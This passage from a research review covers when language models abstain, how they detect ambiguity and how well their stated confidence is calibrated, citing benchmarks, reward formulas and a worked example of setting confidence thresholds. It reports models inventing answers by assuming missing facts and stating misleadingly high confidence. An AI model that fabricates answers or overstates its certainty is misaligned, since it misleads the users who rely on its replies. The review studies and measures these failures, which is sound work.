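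In all three models, endless reasoning was about twice as common as an invented answer. Endless reasoning would leave a user waiting a long time without a reply, which is a fault but not overconfidence.

To find out whether the models had noticed the problem, the researchers interrupted them at several points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases that otherwise reached no conclusion, the model correctly replied "I don't know" at least once. Asking repeatedly makes this more likely, since a model with a 10% chance of giving that reply at each of ten points would give it at least once 65% of the time. The researchers therefore also asked for a reason, and the models often gave the right one. But that request told the model that the problem was unanswerable, so a correct explanation shows that it could find the flaw once told to look for it.

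Liu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity during reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models recognise unsolvable problems internally but fail to act on this. However, the classifiers may partly be detecting doubts the models have already expressed, because the models often write in their reasoning that something is missing, and their internal activity reflects that text.

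Whatever its source, the signal could be used to help models abstain. When a classifier flagged a problem as probably unsolvable, the researchers cut the reasoning short and added an instruction to say "I don't know" if any step relied on missing information. R1-Distill-Llama-8B then abstained on 60.9% of the unsolvable problems, up from 16.9%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell by only one point. Cutting the reasoning short without the instruction raised abstention only to 26.1% and made invented answers more common, so these models also needed a reminder that abstaining was acceptable.

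### Step-by-step prompts that increased abstention

In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that reasoning helped. Their benchmark, Abstain-QA, has 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, one of which is "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, which made the "I Don't Know" option correct. They tested six models that were not trained for long reasoning, including GPT-4 Turbo.

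Nine hundred of the questions concern Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, and ask for example which raga, or scale, derives from another. Few models know much about it. The researchers asked each question with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. They also added either no further instruction, a warning about the cost of wrong answers, or a more severe version of that warning. These are GPT-4 Turbo's results in percent. The rounded figures follow from the published rates:

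| Prompt | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48.0 | 44 | 8 | 32.8 |
| Plain, with warning | 42.6 | 40 | 17 | 50.8 |
| Plain, with severe warning | 38.4 | 31 | 31 | 62.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 40.2 | 20 | 40 | 67.1 |
| Chain-of-thought, with warning | 32.8 | 14 | 53 | 84.8 |
| Chain-of-thought, with severe warning | 34.0 | 16 | 50 | 85.3 |

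The severe warning nearly doubled correct abstentions, from 32.8% to 62.2%, but cut correct answers from 48.0% to 38.4%. Chain-of-thought without any warning produced more correct abstentions, slightly more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones.

Chain-of-thought also made the model abstain more on answerable questions. The gap between its abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions was 27 points, compared with 25 for the plain prompt, so by that measure it was hardly better at telling them apart. But the extra abstentions on answerable questions mostly replaced wrong answers. Chain-of-thought removed 8 points of correct answers and 24 of wrong ones, whereas replacing the same number of answers with "I don't know" at random would have removed about 17 and 15. The benchmark penalises every abstention on an answerable question, yet a user would often prefer "I don't know" to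 a wrong answer.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a correct answer is worth one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. On the answerable questions, chain-of-thought beats the plain prompt when

$$0.402 - 0.20\,c > 0.480 - 0.44\,c$$

which holds when $c$ is above about one third. If errors cost nothing, the plain prompt wins.

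On better-known subjects, chain-of-thought sometimes increased both correct answers and correct abstentions. On MMLU questions, it raised GPT-4 Turbo's correct answers from 77.0% to 80.8% and its correct abstentions from 26.0% to 39.4%. Without a warning, chain-of-thought increased correct abstentions in all six models on both the MMLU and the Carnatic questions, but it reduced correct answers to the Carnatic questions in all six.

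Solved examples had mixed effects. In a smaller test on MMLU, five examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's correct abstentions from 26.0% to 34.2%, and its correct answers rose too. For Mistral 7B with chain-of-thought, the examples lowered correct abstentions from 26.2% to 17.8%.

Asking the models to state their confidence helped less than asking them to reason. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. On the Carnatic questions, this left GPT-4 Turbo's rate of correct abstentions almost unchanged, at 33.3%.

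### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The two results can both be true because the studies compared different things. Madhusudhan and colleagues gave the same models different prompts, while Kirichenko and colleagues compared models with different training. Asking a model to think step by step can help it check an answer, even if training on solvable problems teaches another model to always produce one.

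The question's format also affects whether a model abstains. In Abstain-QA, a model can abstain by choosing one of five listed options. In the ladder problem, all four options were speeds, so s1.1 would have had to reject the question's format to abstain. Telling models they may abstain can partly make up for the lack of such an option. Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) telling models to say "I don't know" or ask for clarification where appropriate. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more, with little increase in needless abstentions. Yet the reasoning models in the studies by Liu and Tsvilodub still often failed to abstain despite similar instructions. A listed option may be easier for models to use than an instruction that permits abstaining.

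The questions are also unanswerable for different reasons. A question about ragas contains all the information an expert needs, but the model lacks the knowledge or no option is right. Reasoning lets it compare each option with what it can recall, and finding no match is a reason to abstain. In the ladder problem, the model can do the mathematics but is missing a number, and reasoning gives it the chance to assume one. Tsvilodub and colleagues also saw models fill gaps with estimates, such as a typical number of students on a campus.

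Abstain-QA also combines "I Don't Know" and "None of the above" in a single option. A model can choose it with complete confidence after identifying the right raga and finding that it isn't listed, or because it lacks any information about ragas. Both count as abstention, so part of the benefit of chain-of-thought may come from better elimination of wrong options rather than better recognition of uncertainty.

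### Asking about ambiguity or inferring it from answers

*Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies ambiguous wording, which neither benchmark above focuses on. The researchers collected 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences and wrote clear versions of each. In one ambiguous sentence, a man in a park admires a *dujuan* (a cuckoo or an azalea) on a branch. The researchers asked eight open-weight models whether each sentence was ambiguous. The table gives macro-F1, which averages performance on ambiguous and clear sentences, in percent for four of the models.

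| Model | Direct question | Three examples | Chain-of-thought | Both | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 27B | 43.1 | 40.8 | 36.3 | 44.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8 | 55.2 | 44.2 | 55.7 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 43.1 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 62.6 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 65.2 | 87.0 |

Chain-of-thought lowered the score in six of the eight models, and three fixed examples lowered it in five, much as CLAMBER's results would suggest. This conflicts with the 2026 study of Chinese ambiguity in newer models, where chain-of-thought helped. The reasoning models in the test by Wu and colleagues often called clear sentences ambiguous, the opposite of the failure in *AbstentionBench*. A model may flag too much when asked to look for ambiguity and too little when asked to answer.

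All eight models improved when given examples that a program chose for their similarity to the test sentence. Some of this gain could be artificial, because each ambiguous sentence has nearly identical clear versions. If the example pool included a version of the test sentence, that version's label would give a strong clue. A much smaller language model that the researchers trained on the task scored 91.8%, higher than any of the prompted models.

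Another approach is to infer ambiguity from a model's answers rather than ask the model about it. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, gave a model a question and a relevant text, asked it several times to list every plausible answer, and counted how often each answer appeared. A small classifier, trained on variations of six examples, used these counts to predict whether the question was ambiguous.

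Having a model list its answers in each sample can help distinguish an ambiguous question from uncertainty about a single answer. Suppose someone asks who first recorded "Sound of Silence", and the text mentions a song by Dami Im and an album by Simon & Garfunkel with similar titles. Over ten samples, a model that treats both readings as valid could list both artists every time, while a model that treats the question as having one answer but is uncertain which would name each artist about five times. With only one answer per sample, the two cases would look the same, which helps explain why Tomov and colleagues found standard uncertainty measures close to useless on ambiguous questions.

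These are the accuracies for Llama-2-70B on three datasets, where guessing gives about 50%:

| Method | ASQA (general knowledge) | PACIFIC (finance) | Abg-CoQA (stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the question is ambiguous | 48.8 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| The same, with chain-of-thought | 56.9 | 44.4 | 48.9 |
| Listing answers, then classifying the counts | 64.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 |

Chain-of-thought helped on one dataset and hurt on another, while listing answers beat the direct question on all three. Even when listing answers, the model still misjudged about 30–40% of questions, and Shi and colleagues mostly supplied the relevant text in advance. Without that text, a model could miss an interpretation of the question because it doesn't know about it. Llama-2 is also an old model, and a newer one might respond better to the direct question.

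### Teaching and prompting newer models to abstain

Tests from 2026 suggest that reasoning does not inevitably lead to a failure to abstain. In the models Tsvilodub and colleagues studied, the first quarter of the reasoning was usually enough to identify the missing information, but the models kept reasoning. Four small reasoning models wrote an average of 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. Human participants took about the same time on both and recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than the models did. However, their task was easier because they chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to raise the problem in a free-text reply.

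The researchers then trained the four models with a reward that favours both a correct outcome and stopping early:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. A model that identifies missing information in sentence 10 and then abstains earns 1 if it stops reasoning there, but 0.625 if it continues to sentence 40.

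This training raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 17.5 points on average and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 3. The reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler reward that ignored length also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Both versions included unanswerable questions in training and rewarded abstention on them. This suggests that the behavior developers reward matters more than whether the model reasons at length, at least in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

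How a model abstains also matters to the user. The model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) learned to give a fixed "I don't know", which a program can count without an AI judge. But the dog's owner wouldn't learn from this reply that the weight is missing. Abstain-R1, a method that *EARS* (2026) describes, rewards a follow-up clarification along with the abstention. *EARS* also cautions that questions researchers have altered to make them unanswerable may not resemble the incomplete requests people really make.

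*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on instructions to robots. Each model saw a photograph with a request, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup or handing over a block without touching it. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on only 39.0% of 6,069 instructions that it should not have carried out. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 abstain less.

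Prompts made a much larger difference. In the best combination of model and prompt, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model for controlling robots, went from abstaining on 16.5% of instructions to abstaining on 93.6%. The prompting methods included warnings and solved examples, so few-shot prompting can greatly increase abstention in recent models. However, every instruction in the benchmark called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The results therefore do not show how many reasonable requests the improved model would refuse.

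## When to trust a model's account of its own certainty

When a model abstains, it warns the user that it may not know the answer. When it answers instead, its stated confidence may be the only warning, and the user has to decide how much to trust a figure such as 90%.

One view is that stated confidence is a learned way of speaking, and that users should ignore it unless someone has checked it against results. The other is that it carries information about whether an answer is right, and that better prompts or training can bring that information out.

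### A way of speaking or a source of information

Developers often finish training a chat model by asking people which of two replies they prefer and rewarding the model for the kind they choose. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced confident wording to this stage. The GPT-3 and Llama 2 models they tested used phrases of uncertainty more often than phrases of certainty before this stage, and less often after it.

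They also tested a reward model, a program that scores replies in place of human raters. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedged phrases −1.86. Each test reply was only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", so correctness can't explain the scores. The human raters were less biased against hedging. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts they preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected.

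A model's confidence can be as uninformative when stated as a number as when stated in words. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) had models answer directly, then reason only if their confidence was low. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, using stated confidence to choose which questions to reason about often worked worse than choosing at random. To keep accuracy within one percentage point of always reasoning, the model could skip reasoning on fewer than 1% of questions when using stated confidence. It could skip about 32% when using the difference between the probabilities of its two most likely tokens.

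The second view is that models have information about whether their answers are right, but their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that simple classifiers trained on models' internal activity could tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where stated confidence was close to chance.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) adds that models form an internal representation of confidence while answering, before anyone asks for a rating. This representation explains a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain. These findings are evidence about where stated confidence comes from, but it could still be inaccurate because the internal estimate could be poor.

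Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 on questions where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Answers with confident wording were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32%. Confident answers were therefore more likely to be right, but anyone who took "I'm certain" literally would have been wrong almost half the time.

### Asking a fresh copy to review the reasoning

Mei and colleagues tested whether reviewing its reasoning would help a model judge its certainty. The model first answered a question and stated its confidence. The researchers then gave that reasoning to the same model in a new conversation and asked how confident it was in the original answer. They did not let it change the answer, because they wanted it to concentrate on the reasoning and not go back and forth between options.

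They tried three prompts on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA:

| Reviewer's prompt | Sees the first confidence | Told to find flaws | Average change in ECE across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Yes | No | Fell on GPQA and StrategyQA, rose on SimpleQA; slightly worse overall |
| Critical | Yes | Yes | Fell on all three |
| Critical, first confidence hidden | No | Yes | Fell on GPQA and SimpleQA, rose on StrategyQA |

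Review affected models differently, which the averages don't show. It improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, most of all on SimpleQA with the two critical prompts, but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The share of Claude's confidence scores between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, while the share in almost every band below 80% shrank. Claude was the best calibrated model before review, so it also had less room to improve.

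A neutral review can add confidence because the reviewer reads a one-sided argument from a model with the same beliefs. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. The fresh copy finds the argument convincing for the same reasons. If it treats the first verdict as independent support, it multiplies the odds:

$$4 \times 4 = 16 \text{ to } 1 \approx 94\%$$

But two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the second opinion adds little evidence and the true figure stays near 80%. Seeing the first copy's confidence may also pull the reviewer's estimate towards it, which is a reason to hide that confidence from the reviewer.

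One chemistry question illustrates both the benefit and its limits. o3-mini chose C with 95% confidence, but the correct answer was D. The neutral reviewer called the reasoning "internally consistent and chemically plausible" and also gave 95%. The critical reviewer gave 75%, and the reviewer that couldn't see o3-mini's confidence gave 80%. However, the critical reviewer didn't find the mistake. It criticized the explanation for lacking detail, which could be said of many correct answers.

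Claude chose A with 90% confidence, and all three of its reviewers raised that to 95%. They shared its mistaken premise about the second reaction, so they approved the conclusion that followed from it.

Asking a reviewer to identify flaws implies that there are some, so it may lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. That would improve the ECE of an overconfident model without helping anyone find its errors. Mei and colleagues again report no AUROC, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from a general drop in confidence.

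### Training a model to state its confidence

Rewarding a model only for correct answers may discourage it from abstaining, and can also make its stated confidence less informative. In *CALIBER*, researchers at Cohere Labs trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 76.1% to 78.9%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502, meaning that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

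Their own method has the model state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering, with a different target for each. If a model solves a problem on half of its attempts, 50% is a good forecast beforehand, but each finished attempt is either right or wrong.

The training works as follows. The model writes 32 responses to a question, each containing a first confidence, reasoning, an answer and a second confidence. A program checks the answers and calculates the share that are right, $s$. Each response then earns

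$$R = c + f + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{before}} - s)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2\bigr]$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $f$ is 1 if the response follows the required format. Training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

If 20 of the 32 answers are right, the target for the first confidence is 62.5% in every response. A wrong answer earns 0.19 from the last term if its second confidence is 90%, and 0.96 if it is 20%. The reward for correctness also matters, because without it a model could score well by giving wrong answers with low second confidence.

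This kind of training compares responses to the same question, so a reward has influence only if it differs between them. All 32 responses share one target for the first confidence, and the other rewards tend to outweigh the reward for matching it. The researchers therefore trained the first confidence using only that reward and the format reward for 400 of the 500 steps in the smaller model and 100 in a model with 30 billion parameters.

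Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used a simpler method. They sampled ten of the model's solutions to each GSM8K training question and took the share that were correct as the confidence label. They then trained the model to state that figure after its answer, without directly training the reasoning or the answer. These labels require an answer key, whereas measuring agreement across samples requires only the model's answers.

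| Model and test | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CALIBER* 7B, mathematics | 0.761 | 0.780 | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| The same, TriviaQA | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| The same, GPQA | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| *CALIBER* 30B, mathematics | 0.751 | 0.817 | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
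| The same, GPQA | 0.540 | 0.580 | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Jang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.687 | 0.713 | 0.207 | 0.057 | 0.506 | 0.813 |
| The same, MATH-500 | 0.412 | 0.566 | 0.473 | 0.178 | 0.496 | 0.630 |

These results favour the second view. On GSM8K, stated confidence went from useless to quite good for finding errors, and accuracy rose slightly. The Cohere researchers chose which version of each model to report by its scores on the mathematics test, which makes those rows look a little better than they should. They made no further selection for TriviaQA or GPQA.

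The improvement transfers unevenly. On GPQA, the smaller *CALIBER* model's ECE fell by more than three quarters while its AUROC stayed the same. Its confidence on hard science questions dropped overall, but it got no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The larger model's forecasts before reasoning were also poor outside mathematics. On SimpleQA, it predicted about an 88% chance of success and got 5% of the questions right. After reasoning, its confidence averaged 53% in right answers and 44% in wrong ones, which was still far too high.

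In one problem about the spread of flu, the smaller model's confidence changed as the researchers wanted. The model predicted 80% confidence, set up an equation with no whole-number solution, guessed 14 and then stated 30% confidence. It told the user about its doubt, whereas the reasoning models in the abstention tests often expressed theirs only in their reasoning.

ECE alone would have been a poor way to judge these methods. When the Cohere researchers asked the larger model for its confidence only before reasoning, its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, almost the same as *CALIBER*'s 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.508, where 0.5 is chance. When Jang and colleagues trained on random labels, which contained no information about individual questions, ECE was only about 0.05 higher than with the correct labels, so about two thirds of the improvement in calibration remained.

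It is less clear that each confidence needs its own training target. Jang and colleagues trained the model's confidence after answering on its success rate for the question. *CALIBER* treats that pairing as a mismatch, but discrimination still improved greatly. In the Cohere tests, a method with the same pairing had a higher AUROC than *CALIBER* on TriviaQA (0.840 against 0.809 in the smaller model). Matched targets seem to help calibration on unfamiliar questions more than they help discrimination.

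Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a single confidence after the answer. A right answer with confidence $p$ earns $2p - p^2$, and a wrong one loses $p^2$. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1 - q)p^2 = q^2 - (p - q)^2$$

which is highest when $p = q$. The model does best by reporting its true chance of being right, and better still by raising that chance. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The baseline figures don't quite fit together, since the paper also gives an overconfidence gap of 0.523, and a gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed ECE. The improvement is large on either measure.

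The Brier score shows whether that model learned to do more than lower its confidence overall. A model that always states its overall accuracy, $a$, has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, here 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.230. The trained model scored 0.166, which is possible only if it gave right answers higher confidence, on average, than wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues also compared training with remedies that take less computation, using five sets of factual questions. Without any remedy, 88.5% of the model's wrong answers had confidence above 50%. Asking the model whether its answer was true cut this share to 39.7% but barely changed ECE. Rescaling the confidences by a common factor cut ECE from 0.357 to 0.185 but left 69.4% of wrong answers above 50%. Training cut ECE to 0.036 and the share of wrong answers above 50% to 3.2%.

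In a second experiment, they trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Leaving the marker out therefore pays when

$$5q - 2(1 - q) > 3.5q$$

or when the chance of being right is above about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, though part of that gain may be a matter of format, since the untrained model completed the required answer line only 58.9% of the time.

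All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and few users can retrain the commercial models they rely on. The experiments mean that, for those users, a model's stated confidence of 90% may or may not be informative, depending on how its developer trained it.

### How people read confidence

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure helps only if people respond to it sensibly. In Zhou and colleagues' first experiment, 25 people played a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI agent. They saw only the opening words of each reply and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was confident or a plain statement, such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it was hedged.

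Without special instructions, only 5% of the models' replies expressed any certainty or doubt. Chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for step-by-step reasoning, raised this to 16%, and direct requests to express certainty or doubt raised it to 65%. So chain-of-thought prompts alone usually produced answers that expressed neither, and people read such answers as confident.

Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each whether they had chosen well. When Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, they made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly 76% of the time during those rounds and only 86% afterwards, although Marvin's wording was then reliable. Players who instead saw five hedged right answers early on recovered fully, to 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers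 excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, but the results suggest that early overconfidence harms later choices more than early caution does.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). A visible chain of thought is a long explanation, so it may raise a reader's trust even if the model's stated confidence doesn't change.

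UC Irvine (2025) reported that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think the models know a calibration gap, and distinguishes it from a discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well people and models tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that reflect the model's uncertainty can narrow both gaps.

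### What a 90% threshold lets through

Suppose a user accepts any answer with stated confidence above 90% and checks the rest by hand. The model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A new prompt then raises every confidence but leaves the answers and their order unchanged:

| Confidence, old prompt | Confidence, new prompt | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 400 | 40 |
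| 85% | 95% | 200 | 100 |
| 75% | 85% | 100 | 160 |

With the old prompt, only the top row passes. With the new one, the top two rows do:

| Measure | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 86.8% | 94.2% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Answers accepted | 440 | 740 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 140 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 9% | 19% |

The number of errors that get through rises from 40 to 140, although the model is no worse at the task or at ranking its answers. Better accuracy might not make up for this. If the new prompt also corrected half the wrong answers in each row, 70 errors would still get through.

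With the new prompt, the user has 300 fewer answers to check, but a 90% threshold implies that errors do serious harm. If confidence is calibrated, that threshold makes sense for a user who gains one point from accepting a right answer and loses nine from accepting a wrong one, because accepting an answer at 90% confidence then breaks even. For that user, the old prompt yields 400 − 9 × 40 = 40 points and the new one yields 600 − 9 × 140 = −660.

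A user who knows about the shift can easily correct for it by setting the threshold to 97% for the new prompt, which accepts the same 440 answers as before.

### Checking a prompt on your own questions

The example suggests a test that needs only a spreadsheet and a set of questions with known answers:

1. Collect questions like the ones the model will face, including some that lack needed information. Divide them at random into two parts.
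2. Run the old and new prompts on all of them, asking for confidence in the same words and at the same point. Count missing and unreadable replies separately.
3. For each prompt, calculate accuracy, mean confidence minus accuracy, and AUROC. If AUROC is near 0.5, ignore the stated confidence.
4. Using the first part only, find the lowest threshold for each prompt that keeps errors among accepted answers at a tolerable rate.
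5. Apply those thresholds to the second part. Prefer the prompt that accepts more answers at the same error rate, after allowing for its cost.
6. Repeat the test when the model, the prompt, the examples or the kind of question changes.

Each prompt needs its own threshold because a shared one would penalise or reward a prompt for its general level of confidence, which is easy to correct. Testing the thresholds on questions that weren't used to set them guards against one that worked by luck. Lewis-Lim and colleagues set their thresholds on a tenth of their questions, tested them on the rest and repeated this with 100 random splits, which also showed how much the results varied.

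The number of accepted answers in the second part limits what the test can establish. With 40 errors among 440 accepted answers, the error rate is 9%, give or take about 3 points. If there are no errors, the user needs 59 accepted answers to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. The user needs 299 accepted answers, again with no errors, to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%.
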